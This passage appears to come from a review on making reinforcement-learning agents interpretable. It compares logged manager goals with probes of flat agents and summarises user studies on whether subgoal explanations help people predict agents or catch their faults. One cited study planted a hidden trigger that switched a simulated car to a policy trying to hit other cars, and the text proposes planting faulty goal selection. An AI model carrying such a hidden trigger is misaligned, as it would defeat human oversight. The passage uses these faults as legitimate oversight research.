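The subgoals in the third stage are states that came a little later in the same recording. Some lead towards the final target and others don't, so each example gets a weight:

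weight = exp(β × (V(w, g) − V(s, g)))

The number β sets how strongly training favours good subgoals. If β is 1, a subgoal that raises the value by 2 counts about 20 times as much as one that lowers it by 1. HIQL, the hierarchical agent that Ahn and colleagues tested with an oracle, trains its manager on the same difference in value. But HIQL's manager has to produce a subgoal every time the agent runs, whereas SAW discards the helper and the subgoals after training. SAW's final policy maps the state and the distant target straight to an action.

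Zhou and Kao compared SAW with HIQL on 20 datasets, and SAW roughly matched or outperformed HIQL on all of them. The table shows success rates on some of them.

| Task | HIQL (hierarchical) | SAW (flat) |
|---|---|---|
| Ant in a large maze | 91% | 90% |
| Ant in a giant maze | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 49% | 46% |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm with drawers, buttons and a window | 38% | 63% |
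| The same arm, working from images | 49% | 47% |

HIQL and SAW reach the target about equally often in the large ant maze, but only HIQL produces goals that someone could log. SAW's training data can't substitute for those goals, because its subgoals are states from old recordings, not choices the agent made. SAW's final policy might still represent intermediate places internally, as the Sokoban agent does. Zhou and Kao measured success and did not test for this.

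HIQL's manager can output goals as either full states or compact latent codes. In experiments, it did equally well with both in the large ant maze, but in giant mazes it failed to learn anything useful unless it used latent codes. Designers who want a hierarchical agent to handle such tasks may have to accept goals that people can't read without a decoder.

### Comparing the two routes

Researchers can use both a goal log and a probe on one agent, since the two provide partly different information. For instance, they could use probes to look for the reasons behind a manager's choice of goal. If the manager in the four-room building always sends the robot to the room with the refrigerator, a probe might detect the refrigerator's position in the manager's activity, and researchers could then edit that activity to confirm that the choice depends on the position.

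| | Logging a manager's goals | Probing a flat agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The designers have to train two levels that work together. Logging is then cheap, though latent goals also need a decoder. | The agent needs no special design. Researchers have to collect labelled runs and train new probes for each agent, and tracing the weights takes much longer. |
| Prior knowledge | People must define the goals in advance, or be able to interpret states or decoded pictures. | People must guess which concepts to look for and have access to the network's activity. |
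| Causal evidence | Replacing a goal is easy, but few studies have done it systematically. Some driving models barely respond to the meaning of their own text. | Strong in Sokoban, where edits redirected the agent in 56% to 99% of puzzles. Weak or mixed in language models. |
| Coverage | Every goal in every run, but not the route between goals or, usually, the reason for choosing them. | Sometimes a whole plan, including routes the agent drops, but only for the concepts probed. The detailed results come from small networks and simple games. |

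None of these studies compares the two routes on the same task. Zhou and Kao came closest by running a hierarchical and a flat agent on the same datasets, but they compared only performance. Their ant maze would suit a direct test. Researchers could decode HIQL's goals into positions and train probes to predict from SAW's activity where the ant will be 25 steps later. They could check which prediction is more accurate, including in mazes neither agent has seen. They could then replace HIQL's goal, edit SAW's activity to represent the same new position, and count how often each ant goes there.

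## Tests of whether goals help people understand an agent

To test whether a record of an agent's goals helps people understand it, researchers have to show people the record and see whether they can predict what the agent will do next, find a fault, or tell when to step in. Asking people which explanation they prefer, or how well they feel they understand the agent, doesn't measure whether they can do these things.

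*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) collects tasks with answers that researchers can mark as right or wrong. People might predict the agent's next action, pick its overall task from a list, or work out what change to the state would make it act differently. When people work alongside an agent, researchers can also measure the team's score and count how often the person and the agent obstruct each other.

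Predicting an agent's next subgoal would be a natural test for long episodes, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for determining an agent's "true" subgoal. For a hierarchical agent, predictions can be checked against the logged goals, provided those goals really drive the worker. Asking someone to name a goal already on the screen would test only reading, so it would be better to ask which goal the manager will select next, or where the agent will be at that point.

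To test how well people find faults, researchers can plant one so that they know the right answer. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a simulated car drove normally until a particular combination of conditions triggered a second policy, which tried to hit other cars. Participants had to pick the trigger from four options.

In *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021), people rated a subgoal as a better explanation of an agent's route than a random step from the same route. That makes subgoals a sensible choice for a summary, but it doesn't show that seeing the subgoals helped anyone predict the route.

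### One step, two possible destinations

A 2022 analysis, which had no participants, shows how a goal could help people understand an agent. A simulated robot stands in the middle of a 12-metre square arena. It has to visit two targets, one on the left and one on the right, in either order. There is an obstacle on the left side. At each step the robot moves 25 centimetres north, south, east or west.

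The analysis explains single steps by reward decomposition. This method splits the reward into parts that people can name, in this case navigation and closeness to the obstacle, and the agent learns a separate value for each part. The value of an action is the sum:

Q(s, a) = Q_navigation(s, a) + Q_obstacle(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return from taking action a in state s and then following its policy. Comparing two actions part by part shows what the agent gains and gives up by choosing one over the other.

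At the centre of the arena, a flat agent slightly preferred east, and the obstacle barely affected its values. This could mean that the robot was going to the right-hand target, far from the obstacle, or that it was taking one step away from the obstacle before turning left, in which case a person might need to intervene. When the researchers edited the state so that the right-hand target counted as already visited, the obstacle values became noticeably larger. The explanation of a single step therefore depended on where the robot would go next, which the explanation didn't show.

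The researchers then trained a hierarchical agent whose manager selects one of 121 points on a grid as the goal. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern in the results:

| Goal | Action | Navigation value | Obstacle value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, beyond the obstacle | west | −20 | −9 | −29 |
| Left, beyond the obstacle | south | −22 | −3 | −25 |
| Right, across open ground | east | −20 | −0.5 | −20.5 |
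| Right, across open ground | south | −24 | −0.4 | −24.4 |

When the goal is on the left, the robot goes south because the detour scores 2 worse on navigation but 6 better on the obstacle. When the goal is on the right, it goes east because that is the direct route. Someone who knows the goal can judge whether the obstacle should affect the robot's choice.

The goal alone would not explain the step south, since it contains no information about the obstacle. The goals were also easy to read only because the designers had manually defined them as positions. The values can mislead too, because a small obstacle penalty could mean either that the agent has learned to keep clear of the obstacle or that it hasn't yet learned to avoid it. The researchers left a study with people for future work and considered it the most important next step.

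An earlier study of this kind tested reward decomposition without goals. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people with no background in AI watch a flat agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the participants predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw what it did. Depending on their group, they also saw bars showing the parts of each action's value, saliency maps, both or neither.

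People who saw the bars described the agent's method better afterwards (p = .012). Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies. But no group got better at predicting what the agent would do over the session. At three of the decisions, people who saw both bars and maps predicted worst and people who saw neither predicted best, apparently because the full display was too much to take in.

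Adding a goal to such a display might resolve an ambiguity, but it also gives people more to read, and they already have a lot to read for an agent like Director, which has hundreds of goals per episode.

### Identifying an agent's task

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to work out what four flat agents had learned to do in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. One agent earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, a third for staying alive and the last for losing a life quickly. The researchers call these aims goals, but they are overall tasks, not intermediate targets set by a manager.

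Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. The answer choices were always the same four tasks, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
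| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they gave little more than half as many correct answers after reading it. Ratings alone would not have shown this gap. Of the 48 answers they gave with the highest confidence after reading such a description, only 21% were correct.

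People shown the reward forecasts did better than guessing mainly because of one task. Losing a life was the only task with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs, and they got it right 50.5% of the time. On the other three tasks, they averaged about 30%.

The two explanations that covered a longer period did best, which is encouraging for goal-state trajectories. But the explanations also differed in medium, and the most successful one showed only states and actions, which a flat agent produces too. Towers and colleagues didn't test a hierarchical agent, so their results can't show what a list of goals would add.

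### Advice that comes with a subgoal

The best evidence that subgoals help people catch mistakes comes from a planner, not a reinforcement learner. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022), people ran a simulated restaurant kitchen with advice from software. Some saw only the recommended action, such as "Chop the tomato." Others also saw the subgoal, as in "Chop the tomato for the salad meal." A third version of the advice linked the action to later steps that depended on it, and might list every dish that needed tomato.

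The study had 105 participants in seven groups of 15. Three groups each received one of these kinds of advice from a reliable planner, three received them from a planner that gave bad advice about 15% of the time, and one group had no advice. Among the groups with the unreliable planner, people who saw subgoals avoided more of the bad advice. This difference was statistically significant in one of the two games, where it was about one standard deviation compared with each of the other kinds of advice. All three groups followed good advice at similarly high rates, so the subgoals didn't simply make people suspicious of all advice.

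Everyone then played a final game without help. Both groups that had seen subgoals delivered their meals with less delay than people who had received only recommendations from the unreliable planner. Das and colleagues report no significant advantage for these two groups over people who had never received advice. In a separate study, 20 people watched short clips and preferred the explanations with subgoals to both alternatives.

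How much a label helps depends on the kind of mistake. The researchers created bad advice by replacing an action for one meal with an action for a later meal. A label naming the later meal would make that mistake visible to anyone keeping track of the orders. The equivalent mistake in a hierarchical agent is a manager selecting the wrong goal. A subgoal label would help much less if the manager chose the right goal but the worker pursued it badly, as when the robot in the four-room building knocks over the vase on its way to the kitchen.

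The subgoals were also correct by design, because people had defined them in advance and software matched each action to a meal. A learned agent's goals might not match what its worker is doing.

### Preferring an explanation without predicting better

*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations from a hierarchical model and a flat one. Both models decide what kind of remark a robot should make in a group conversation and whom it should address. They are Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number, and they learned from recorded conversations, not by reinforcement learning. The hierarchical model decides in stages. For example, it chooses whether to address one person or the group, and whether to start a topic or respond, before it chooses the type of remark.

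Twenty people watched clips of the robot and read explanations of its choices. In 80 side-by-side comparisons, they chose the hierarchical explanation 45 times and the flat one 23 times. They judged both acceptable seven times and neither five times. The preference was statistically significant (p = .014), but the difference in satisfaction ratings (3.59 for hierarchical, 3.34 for flat) was not.

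People predicted what the robot would do no better with either kind of explanation than with none. This is weak evidence that the explanations were useless for prediction, because each person saw only two clips with each kind. The task was also hard because several responses were often reasonable at the same point in a conversation.

Nigro and colleagues generated the explanations from decision trees fitted to the models' predictions, so people read about an approximation of each model. The stages are also parts of a single decision, whereas a manager sets a series of goals over time. For goal-state trajectories, the study mainly serves as a warning that people may prefer a layered explanation even when it doesn't improve their predictions.

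### Working with an agent that announces its goals

An earlier experiment did find that explanations of a hierarchical agent helped people anticipate it. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, wrote a two-level policy by hand for a helper in Minecraft. In their first study, 48 people watched the game with no explanation, with a short phrase giving the policy's current output, and with the decision trees that made up the policy. The game stopped every two minutes so that they could answer questions. Explanations improved people's awareness of how the helper made decisions and what it would do next, but made no significant difference to their awareness of the current situation, which they could already see on the screen.

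In a second study, people built a house with the helper. Explanations improved beginners' performance, although the more detailed ones could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations, probably because the explanations distracted them more than the information helped.

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) showed people the goals of a learned agent. They used HA², a manager-worker design adapted from FuN in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025). HA² replaces FuN's latent directions with a list of readable subtasks, such as "place onion in pot". During training, the worker earns +1 for completing the right subtask and −1 otherwise.

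The 38 participants each played four 80-second sessions of Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent cook together in a cramped kitchen. Fourteen people saw the agent's goals as text, ten heard them as speech and fourteen received no messages. The manager selects a subtask at every step, ten times a second, or about 800 times per session. In a pilot, people couldn't keep up with a constant stream of messages, so the final system sent them only at useful moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way. Messages were at least six seconds apart, so at most 14 selections per session reached the participant.

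| Measure | No messages | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per session, in points | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

People who received messages scored about half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't (d = 0.51, p = .136) and improved faster (d = 0.59, p = .087). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study was large enough to detect only large effects reliably. The people with messages may also have improved faster because they started further behind. Assuming linear improvement, the averages and slopes imply that they were about 18 points behind in the first session and about 4 points behind in the last.

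Speech did weaken people's sense of a working bond with the agent. People who heard spoken messages rated the bond lower than people in either of the other groups (p = .003 for the overall difference), and the type of message accounted for about 28% of the variation in ratings. Text had no such effect, but several people in that group hadn't noticed the messages until the later sessions. The quality of the synthetic voice also varied between browsers, which may have influenced the ratings.

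Fernandes and Sardinha attribute the weaker bond to broken expectations. One participant, who saw the messages as text, noticed that the agent would announce one action and then do another. The manager could change its selection a tenth of a second after a message, so a message could be accurate when the agent sent it but useless for predicting what the agent would do next. An agent like HIRO, which keeps its target for a fixed number of steps, would avoid some of these mismatches. The worker may also have failed at some of the announced subtasks. Researchers could separate the two causes by checking the log to see whether the manager changed its selection before the worker had finished.

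Fernandes and Sardinha propose a manager that keeps its goals for longer and a model of the human partner that lets the agent respond to what the person is doing. Most of their participants were experienced gamers, and Paleja and colleagues' results suggest that beginners might benefit more. The study measured scores, workload and attitudes, but not whether participants could predict the agent's next move or find a fault.

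### A test for goal-state trajectories

These studies suggest a way to test goal-state trajectories directly. One group of participants would see only the states and actions from a hierarchical agent's runs, and another would also see the goals. This follows Gyevnar and Towers's advice to include a baseline without an explanation, and it keeps the agent's behaviour the same for everyone. A third group could see goals taken from a different run. If this group were just as confident as the people who saw the real goals, their confidence would be weak evidence that the goals were informative.

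Participants would predict where the agent will be when it receives its next goal, and say when they would stop it. They would also look for faults planted in both levels, such as a manager that selects unsuitable goals and a worker that fails to pursue good ones. Researchers would record participants' confidence in every answer to see whether the goals make people more accurate or only more confident. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups with 80% power, they would need just over 60 people in each, several times as many as in most of the groups above.

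The hardest faults to find would be those that leave the goal column looking normal. In the four-room building, a manager that follows the refrigerator instead of the cup selects the kitchen in 95% of layouts, as a sound manager would. People who saw its goals in those layouts might well feel more confident that they understood the robot, and still send it to the wrong room when someone leaves the cup in the study.
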